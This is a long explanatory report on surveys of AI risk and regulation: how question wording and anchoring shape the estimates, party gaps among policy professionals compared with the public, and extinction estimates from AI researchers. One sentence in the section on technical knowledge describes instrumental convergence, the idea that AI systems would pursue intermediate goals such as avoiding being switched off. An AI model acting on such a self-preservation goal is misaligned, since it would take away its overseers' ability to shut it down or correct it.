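Here r is the chance in a single year. A 5 percent chance over the 24 years to 2050 implies a yearly chance of about 0.2 percent. The same yearly risk gives about 2 percent over ten years and 10 percent over fifty, so people with identical beliefs could give very different answers to surveys that ask about different periods. But people may expect the yearly risk to rise as AI becomes more capable, which makes it harder to convert one answer into another.

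In Elsey and Moss's survey of the public, 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so for fifty years. When YouGov asked without a deadline, 44 percent said that extinction from AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely. The two surveys offered different answer options, but YouGov's respondents may also have been thinking of the very distant future.

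A deadline in the question can make people who largely agree look like opponents. FRI brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. Rodriguez and Harris report that the concerned group put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. FRI also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population. On that question, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

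To find out when people expect a technology to arrive, a surveyor can name a date and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the date. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median AI researcher saw a 25 percent chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and gave 2050 as the year the chance would reach 50 percent. These answers are compatible, but a headline based on the first would make such AI sound much closer.

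Fewer people mention AI when they are asked to name threats themselves. Rethink Priorities describes a study in which about 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents included AI when they listed possible causes of human extinction. When Elsey and Moss offered a list and asked for the single most likely cause, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. Both results are consistent with YouGov's 44 percent, because a person may not think of AI until a pollster mentions it, or can think AI somewhat likely to cause extinction but nuclear war more likely.

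### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

FRI also put questions from its tournament to the public through the online platform Prolific. It first asked 912 college graduates to answer in percentages. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2 percent. These figures were close to those of the experts and superforecasters.

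FRI then went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a person ever being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000). This time, respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. Rodriguez and Harris report the results.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Change |
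|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

With about eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to fewer than 300. A government weighing the costs and benefits of AI safety rules could reach opposite conclusions from the same people's answers.

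FRI changed both the answer format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Format alone affects how large a risk seems. People generally see a 5 percent chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). But format alone is unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold change.

Anchoring is a more likely explanation. People who are unsure of a number tend to give answers close to numbers they have just seen. A percentage question brings to mind whole numbers from 0 to 100, so 1 or 2 percent may feel like the smallest sensible answer. Examples with odds of one in several million make much smaller answers feel normal.

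FRI found some support for this in a follow-up. When it removed the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than a specific number.

Respondents probably had no precise belief to report, so the lower figures are not necessarily their true beliefs. The ratio between their estimates was more stable. They rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in the first format and twice as likely in the second. Comparisons between risks within one survey may therefore be more trustworthy than the probabilities.

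The most common answer on extinction in IST's survey was "below 1 percent", which could mean 1 in 200 or 1 in 30 million.

FRI has also been testing which question formats make people's estimates more accurate, using unlikely events whose true probabilities are known, such as deaths from lightning. Its research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that some formats seemed to work better than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part so far.

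### Seeing a 5 percent chance and expecting a disaster

Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe thinks there is a 95 percent chance it will not happen. If 100 people all give exactly 5 percent, all of them see "at least a 5 percent chance" of a catastrophe, but none of them expects one.

The choice of threshold can therefore make the same answers sound alarming or reassuring. In the IST survey, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 percent lowers the share of respondents counted as worried from 40 to 26 percent, and neither figure shows how many thought a catastrophe more likely than not. Even professionals can confuse these claims, as IST did in its press release with the result on loss of control.

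A low probability of disaster can still justify action. Few people expect their house to burn down, but many buy insurance. A legislator who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of ten million deaths could support strict rules and still not expect the disaster to happen.

### Are policy professionals less affected?

The evidence on SB 1047, forced choices and small probabilities all comes from the public. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried its examples and "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. In the tournament, experts' answers clearly changed with the event or the deadline, which is reasonable because the question was different. This does not show whether examples, question order or one-sided descriptions also influence their answers.

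The wording of a question may well influence policy professionals less on subjects they know. A state senator who has spent months on an AI bill doesn't need a pollster's two-sentence description to know what it does, and someone who has already settled on a probability can give it in any format. But many policy professionals, including most of the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, have not felt informed enough to make decisions about AI.

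Kertzer found that most experiments had similar effects on elites and ordinary citizens, which gives some reason to expect the same when the wording of AI policy questions changes. However, small elite samples could have hidden some real differences, and the experiments concerned political behaviour in general rather than AI policy.

People who are skilled in politics are not necessarily good at estimating small probabilities. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI and put it at perhaps 15 percent. That is more than twice the 6 percent that FRI's experts gave for extinction from all causes. Some of IST's specialists also struggled with the format of its questions about dates.

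The best way to settle the question would be to run an experiment, asking half of a legislature's members for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X", with and without examples. Samples of legislators are usually too small to detect a five-point effect, but an effect close to the size of FRI's would show up in a few dozen answers.

### How to read a single percentage

1. Find the full question and every answer option. If the pollster has not published them, treat the percentage as a rough indication at most.
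2. Check who answered that particular question, how many they were, and how the surveyor found them.
3. Read what respondents saw beforehand, including earlier questions, and note whether they heard about both benefits and costs.
4. For support, think of the mildest policy that a person could have had in mind when agreeing. The result is evidence of support for that policy, and perhaps for nothing stronger.
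5. Look at how many people were undecided. If there was no such option, assume that some of the majority had no firm opinion.
6. For risk, write down the event, the deadline and the probability threshold, and check whether respondents typed a number or chose a range.
7. Put all of this into one sentence, and compare it with the headline.

For the IST survey, that sentence would read, "In mid-2026, 40 percent of 111 US national security specialists, whom IST reached through its professional network, saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050."

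## How do their views differ from the public's?

Policy professionals and the American public mostly agree that AI needs careful management and that government should play a part. The clearest difference is that Democratic and Republican policy professionals seem to disagree with each other more than Democratic and Republican voters do. These comparisons are rough because researchers have rarely asked both groups the same question and have mostly surveyed the public. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, use a database of 218 studies of attitudes to AI from 2014 to 2023, 189 of which surveyed the public.

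### Similar questions, asked seven months apart

Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators reused many questions from an earlier survey of the public. That survey, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), questioned 3,524 American adults in May 2021 through an online platform that matched its sample to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The legislators received their invitations that December, so both surveys predate ChatGPT. Both introduced AI with nearly the same definition and the same examples.

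The closest match is on whether AI should be "carefully managed", which legislators and the public both answered on a five-point scale. Ninety-six percent of legislators agreed, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the public as highly supportive too.

They took the phrase from *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), an early study of American opinion. Later surveys measured agreement with a similar statement, that AI requires careful management. According to AI Impacts, a research group that lists such polls, 83 percent of the public agreed in 2018, and 91 percent agreed in an online survey of 4,000 Americans and Europeans reported in 2023. The later figures are partial results and may not be representative.

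If public agreement in 2021 was between those two figures, agreement among legislators was 5 to 13 points higher. But few people in either group disagreed, with 5 percent of the public doing so in 2018, 3 percent in the later survey, and at most 4 percent of legislators. The gap therefore comes mostly from members of the public who had no view, rather than from people who opposed careful management.

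Both groups were less enthusiastic about government regulation. The public was "generally supportive" of it but supported careful management more, and just under half of the legislators chose formal regulation. These levels of support are not comparable, because the public rated a single statement while legislators chose among three approaches.

The two groups also divided in similar ways. Older and more conservative members of the public were more hesitant about using AI but less supportive of government regulation. Republican legislators were likewise almost as worried as Democrats about social and ethical risks but much less willing to regulate formally. Attitudes to government seem to have mattered more to support for regulation than attitudes to AI did.

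O'Shaughnessy and colleagues studied the public's support for using, managing and regulating AI with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. In their model, people's background and cultural values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) affect how much benefit they expect from AI, and all three affect their support.

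The full model explained 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation. That fell to 8 percent without the links from cultural values, but only to 19 percent without the links from expected benefit. A person who comes to expect more benefit from AI may therefore want to use it more without changing her mind about regulating it. Which factors influence which is an assumption of the model, though, and a survey taken at one time cannot prove it.

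### Which uses worried each group?

Members of the public and legislators read the same short arguments for and against AI in policing, labour automation, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and slightly different arguments about content recommendations. But the answer options differed. Legislators weighed risks against benefits, while members of the public said whether they supported each use and whether they wanted it managed or regulated.

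The public was divided on self-driving cars and on automating labour. A comparison group of 425 graduate students, who had just taken an AI course and mostly worked in computing, overwhelmingly supported self-driving cars and also favoured automating labour. Only about 30 percent of legislators thought the risks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits, and fewer than a quarter thought so about automating labour. On these two uses, legislators' views look closer to those of technology workers than to the public's. Some of that similarity may come from the answer options, since a legislator could say that the benefits were greater and still want careful regulation.

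Legislators and the public split in similar ways over AI in policing and weapons. Republican legislators were much less worried than Democratic legislators about the use of AI to predict crime and in autonomous weapons. Conservative members of the public were more supportive of both uses, though less supportive of AI in general. However, Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Democrats among the public were more willing than Republicans to support predictive policing, despite trusting the police less. The pattern may have changed since 2021, or it may depend on how the question describes the police.

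Unlike legislators, members of the public judged the risks of nuclear power, vaccines and other technologies before answering the AI questions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues classed the least attentive quarter of their combined sample as inattentive, including 26 percent of the public and 14 percent of the students. Removing these people changed the results little.

### What did the public want in 2025 and 2026?

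Large majorities of the public favor regulation in recent polls, but groups that campaign for it sponsored many of those polls. The most detailed is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents came from online panels that people join by choice, so the institute's 4.2-point margin of error covers only part of the possible error.

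Respondents chose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

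A ban lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe had 63 percent support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. Two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first case apparently preferred something milder when it was offered, so a poll that offers only a ban is weak evidence of how many people would choose it over other options.

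In a 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87 percent of Britons supported a law requiring developers to prove that their AI is safe, and 60 percent supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Some people who supported a ban or a pause in these polls might have preferred strict safety standards.

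The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters in June 2025 for the trade group TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Sixty-nine percent agreed that a patchwork of state AI laws would entrench large developers and make it harder for small companies to compete. Voters who agreed might still want their state to regulate AI if they care more about safety than about competition.

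University surveys, which have no campaigning sponsor, also find support for regulation, but less uniformly. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, majorities in both parties said that government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*, a report on a 50-state survey by several universities, describes attitudes to regulation as divided. Views varied widely by state and did not follow the usual split between Republican and Democratic states.

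Another poll, described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict AI regulation. The pollsters found no significant effect of party after controlling for income, ideology, age and other traits. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

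The public supports regulation, but Dreksler and colleagues found that its trust in technology companies to govern themselves was low to middling, and its trust in governments was often little higher. British MPs in 2023 and tech policy professionals in 2021 had similar doubts about regulators.

### Where the parties differ more

The next table compares party gaps among policy professionals and the public. The questions differ, so the gaps are more informative than the levels.

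| Group | What respondents supported | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Formal regulation, from three options | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Congressional aides, Capitol Pulse | Regulation by the federal government, not industry | 96% | 77% | 19 points |
| Local officials, 2023 | Government regulation | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| US public, Cobb County Courier | Strict regulation | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
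| Likely voters, AI Policy Institute | Government-led standards, not company-led | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
| Likely voters, AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, not no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 points |

Congressional aides and likely voters were asked the most similar questions, which offered a choice between government and companies. The party gap was 19 points among aides and 6 among voters. This comparison is suggestive at best because CNCT's sample size is unknown, and if only 50 aides from each party answered, chance could explain the difference between the gaps.

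The table also leaves out broad questions on which legislators hardly differed by party, such as whether social and ethical risks are a major concern. Party gaps are still plausibly wider among professionals than among the public, because politicians and their staff usually know their party's position on the size of government, while many voters have never connected AI with that issue.

The AI Policy Institute overstates its findings when it calls party differences among voters negligible. It reports that at least 65 percent of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested, but by its own figures, 61 percent of Republicans preferred government-led standards and 49 percent supported coordinating standards with allies. The option for mandatory standards also mentioned extreme risks they would address, such as bioweapons, which may have narrowed the party gap on that question. Jacobson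 and colleagues, drawing on the review by Dreksler and colleagues, say the public's party divides over AI governance are growing.

### Which results are comparable?

Eighty-six percent of congressional aides chose federal regulation over private industry, while 62 percent of likely voters chose government-led standards. The aides apparently had no "not sure" option. Excluding undecided voters, 72 percent chose government, which reduces the gap from 24 points to 14. The remaining gap could come from the unknown sample of aides or from the wording, because a voter may want companies to write the standards and a government agency to enforce them.

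**Federal or state rules.** The AI Policy Institute found that 16 percent of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let them set their own rules without that limit. The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But the 50 percent might want federal law to replace state rules once it passes. If so, 66 percent would not want states to keep regulating AI after Congress acts.

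Thirty-seven percent of congressional aides wanted only federal rules, and 71 percent of senior K Street figures wanted Congress to be the main regulator. Comparing either percentage with the 16 percent would exaggerate the gap, because an aide who wants one national law could easily agree with the half of voters who would let states act until Congress passes one.

Eighty-four percent of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 87 percent of security specialists saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The figures are close by coincidence, because the specialists estimated how likely the risk was, while the voters gave a single answer on whether it was serious and whether Congress should act, with no time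 frame.

Specialists' and the public's answers on speed and safety can't be compared directly, because the surveys offered them different options. Thirty-two percent of specialists chose safety, while nearly three-quarters of the public in the Future of Life Institute's survey favored slow, heavily regulated development. But another 38 percent of specialists chose to balance speed and safety, and someone who wants a balance might still support heavy regulation.

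**Optimism.** Fifty-six percent of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, while 18 percent were more excited. Among British MPs in May 2023, 44 percent were optimistic and 27 percent pessimistic. Because the two polls differ in country, year and wording, comparing them cannot establish that politicians are more hopeful. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the British public, like the American one, may be more concerned than optimistic, though surveys disagree. This is slightly better evidence of a gap because it concerns the same country as the MP poll.

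British politicians' views on ControlAI's proposals are even harder to compare with the public's, because the politicians signed a statement rather than answering a poll.

### How much of the gap is about who the elites are?

Politicians and officials differ from the public in age, sex, education and income as well as in their jobs. Some differences of opinion may therefore come from these demographic differences rather than from experience in government. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested how differently elites and the public think, and why.

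He first gathered experiments that researchers had run on samples of both elites and the public, and compared how the same treatment, such as changing the facts of an imaginary foreign crisis, affected the two groups. He found significant differences in 19 of 162 estimates. Chance alone would produce about eight, so there may be some real differences, but not many.

Kertzer then compared the opinions of leaders and the public in 12 rounds of foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. Here the groups did disagree, but differences in their makeup explained many of the gaps better than leaders' expertise did. This comparison is more relevant to AI polls, which mostly measure opinions rather than reactions to an experiment.

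A rough calculation shows how the proportion of women in a group could affect its answers on AI. Among the AI Policy Institute's likely voters, 65 percent of women were more concerned than excited, compared with 47 percent of men. Women made up only 31 percent of state legislators when Jacobson and colleagues surveyed them. If the voters had the same mix of men and women as the legislators, and nothing else changed, about 53 percent would be more concerned than excited, instead of 56 percent.

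Age would have the opposite effect. Seventy-three percent of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Because of age alone, a legislature with many older members might worry more than the public, and an office of congressional aides in their twenties might worry less.

In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, people who had higher incomes, worked in analytical jobs or lived in cities were more supportive of using AI but also more likely to want it managed and regulated. Many policy professionals fit that description. The tech policy professionals surveyed in 2021 were also both hopeful and cautious, and their work in policy may have contributed little to those views.

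Differences in age, sex, education and party can't fully explain why legislators' views differ from the public's, because legislators, unlike voters answering a poll, have to consider who will pay for a rule and whether an agency can enforce it. To separate the two explanations for views on AI, a surveyor would need to ask legislators and a large public sample the same questions, then compare each legislator with members of the public who are similar in those four ways.

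### Do politicians know what the public thinks?

Even a politician who wants to follow public opinion may misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 politicians who were serving in or running for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated how many of their constituents supported policies on a total of nine issues, and the researchers compared these guesses with estimates of opinion in each district.

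Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suggest that contact with voters may be part of the reason. Republican citizens had been especially likely to write to or call legislators, so a politician who judged public opinion by those letters and calls would get a skewed sample.

In a 2019 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged their constituents more. Their own opinions also affected their guesses.

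Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira (2024) studied unelected groups such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. These groups were about as inaccurate as politicians at guessing public opinion, but their guesses did not consistently lean conservative. They tended to think that the public shared their own views, which psychologists call a false consensus effect. This held across parties and occupations.

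The studies lead to different predictions about how people in policy misjudge public opinion on AI. If politicians still overestimate conservative opinion, they should underestimate public support for regulating AI. If false consensus matters more, an aide who favours regulation should overestimate that support, and a lobbyist who wants one federal law should overestimate how many voters would bar states from making their own. Either bias could lead a Republican legislator who opposes formal regulation to underestimate public support for it.

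Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI. Legislators may find it harder to guess public opinion on AI than on issues such as gun control, because many voters have no settled view of AI and because, according to Northeastern University, differences in opinion between states do not follow party lines. A legislator who assumes that voters in a Republican state oppose AI rules could easily be wrong.

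National polls may not help congressional offices much in judging what their voters want. Most of the detailed figures come from campaigners or industry groups, and an office that reads only one side's polls could get a distorted picture. A surveyor could measure how far offices misjudge their voters by asking congressional aides to guess how voters in their state would choose between government-led and company-led standards, and putting the same choice to a large sample of voters in each state.

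## How do their views differ from those of AI researchers?

AI policy specialists seem to agree with AI researchers more than the published percentages suggest. The median AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 or 10 percent. Most of the national security specialists in the IST survey put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. But the two groups were estimating the chances of different events over different periods, which could account for the whole gap. Nobody appears to have asked legislators or congressional aides for such an estimate, so they can't be compared with researchers.

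### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes them.

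| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | 10% |

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six publications and conferences, about 20,000 people. It offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would be no more likely to reply than others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording of the questions about extinction. Each respondent got one of the first three questions below, chosen at random, and a version of the fourth.

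| Question in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| Chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

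The answer to the second question should not be higher than the answer to the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians also exaggerate the difference. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half the respondents answer 10 or more. Across the 2023 questions, the share who did so ranged from 38 to 51 percent.

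The same effect makes the rise since 2023 look larger than it was. For the first question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. If about half of the 2024 respondents got that question, as in 2023, chance alone could almost explain the rise in the mean. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but less so than the doubled median suggests.

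Researchers' answers varied widely around both medians. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers to the first question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the December 2024 respondents answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. A 2019 survey of 296 researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of only 2 percent for an "extremely bad" outcome.

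Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics have objected to the questions. AI Impacts replies that half of its 2023 respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Members of the public in FRI's experiment with odds may have meant a tiny chance when they gave a larger one. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents who typed 5 percent did the same, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1. It accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction and how much to humans permanently losing power.

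### The same questions for computer scientists and think-tank staff

The cleanest comparison comes from a panel that includes both groups. FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts and the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in August and September 2025:

- 97 research staff at policy think tanks
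- 63 computer scientists
- 60 economists
- 57 people from industry

An automated summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's post introducing the panel describes the differences between these four groups as statistically small. If that is right, AI policy analysts expect roughly the same progress from AI as people who study or build it.

With 63 computer scientists and 97 think-tank researchers, a difference of up to about 16 percentage points in the share giving a particular answer could easily be due to chance, so "statistically small" does not mean that the groups agree. The finding also comes from the panel's early surveys, which were mostly about how quickly AI would advance and spread, and people can agree on that but disagree about how dangerous AI is.

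The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but its published summary does not split the answers by profession. The table shows the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
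| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the same survey, the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a larger disaster by the same date, the panel's estimate was around 1 to 5 percent. No known difference between professions is nearly as large as this gap.

These experts are not a sample of AI researchers, although news reports could easily describe them as one. In the 2025 survey, more than a third worked at policy think tanks, and fewer than a quarter were computer scientists.

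### What the Delphi study adds

In the MIT Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, then revised their answers after reading one another's reasoning. They gave the highest probability, 21.5 percent (95 percent interval 16.9 to 26.4), to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. They gave competition between AI developers or states a probability of 16.6 percent.

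These figures are averages, while most of the other surveys report medians. A few very high answers can pull an average far above the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the average answer to the first question was more than three times the median. For this reason alone, the Delphi averages can't show that the study's panel was more worried than other experts. The study also set a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, and it warns that small changes to its definitions could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

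The expert panel gave AI developers and governance bodies, including governments and regulators, the most responsibility for dealing with these risks. That fits policy professionals' support for regulation, but the panel was not choosing between laws.

### Why most estimates can't be subtracted

| Respondents | Event | Period | Median, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
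| AI authors, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | No deadline | 10% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI authors, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies because of AI | By 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
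| IST security specialists, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% |
| IST security specialists, 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people | By 2050 | Typically 1% to under 5% |
| IST security specialists, 2026 | Human extinction | 50 years | Below 1% |

Two rows show how two groups differ only if everything else in the rows matches. The security specialists' 33 percent and the AI authors' 10 percent, for instance, are estimates of different events. The AI authors were estimating the chance that a loss of control destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, while the specialists could count one that harmed nobody. The gap therefore doesn't show that the specialists are far more afraid of losing control.

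The two groups' answers on extinction are closer. The AI researchers' median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment in the next 100 years, and most security specialists put extinction below 1 percent for the next 50. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 5 percent over 100 years would be about 2.5 percent over 50. If the researchers also thought disempowerment one and a half times as likely as extinction, extinction alone would come to 1 percent, and the gap would almost disappear. How they would divide the risk is unknown, so this calculation shows only that the two groups could agree.

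The comparison between LEAP and IST weakly suggests the opposite. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than 10 million people, so the IST event is at least as likely as the LEAP event. Yet the LEAP experts gave the deadlier event a 5 percent chance if AI progresses rapidly, which suggests that they were more worried than the security specialists. The 1 percent chance they gave it if progress is slow does not suggest this.

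Combining the LEAP figures into one estimate would require the probability of each scenario. The panel forecast those probabilities only indirectly, by predicting how its members would later classify AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported these answers misleadingly, and the institute corrected it after readers complained.

The date of a survey also matters. In December 2024, the AI authors gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The IST specialists' median date for AGI was ten years earlier, 2032, but they answered about 18 months later and under an easier definition, since AGI need not be cheaper than people.

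In a newer poll, researchers' forecasts were close to those of the IST specialists. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Twenty-two percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent expected it in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would by 2031, compared with the 63 percent of IST specialists who expected it by 2032. The Cybernews poll was small, and its definition of AGI was even easier to meet.

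### Does technical knowledge make people more worried?

Researchers know more than most policy professionals about how AI works, but they often know little about the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and surveyed the 111 AI experts who responded. Sixty-three percent of them had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

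The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Field asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average answers to four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
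| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but there were very few safety researchers. There were probably seven, since every average in their column matches a whole number divided by seven. Most came from a fellowship in Cambridge to which Field also belonged.

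It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people read about it. Field concludes that advocates should explain the basic concepts better, but that would help only if reading itself affects how worried people are.

AI Impacts found a much weaker pattern in its larger sample. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

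Most of the IST specialists worked on AI's risks in their jobs and may have known the arguments better than many machine-learning researchers did, so technical knowledge seems a poor explanation for any difference between the two groups. Technical knowledge may matter more for legislators and local officials, many of whom feel less informed about AI.

### Do researchers worry less about misuse and rivals?

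Misuse by adversaries topped the IST specialists' list of threats. That might be expected of national security specialists, who spend their careers thinking about hostile states and terrorists, while researchers might be expected to worry about what AI does by itself.

But the AI researchers also worried more about people misusing AI than about a powerful AI itself. In December 2024, 83 percent of them were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, according to Portfolio, and 77 percent were as concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70 percent had this level of concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46 percent had it about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

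Portfolio describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median of 10 percent, because someone can take a small chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about existing problems.

AI researchers and security specialists may still rank dangers differently. The researchers put false information first, while the security specialists put adversaries ahead of disinformation. However, IST asked about threats to US national security, which makes people more likely to think of adversaries. Its respondents also chose three dangers, while the researchers rated each one separately.

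The surveys give little sign that security specialists are keener on speed than AI researchers, though a focus on rivals might make them so, since slowing down could let China catch up. Of the AI authors, 34 percent wanted faster global progress over the next five years, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower progress. The IST specialists answered a different question but were split about as evenly between speed, balance and safety. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, nearly 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow down the most advanced AI.

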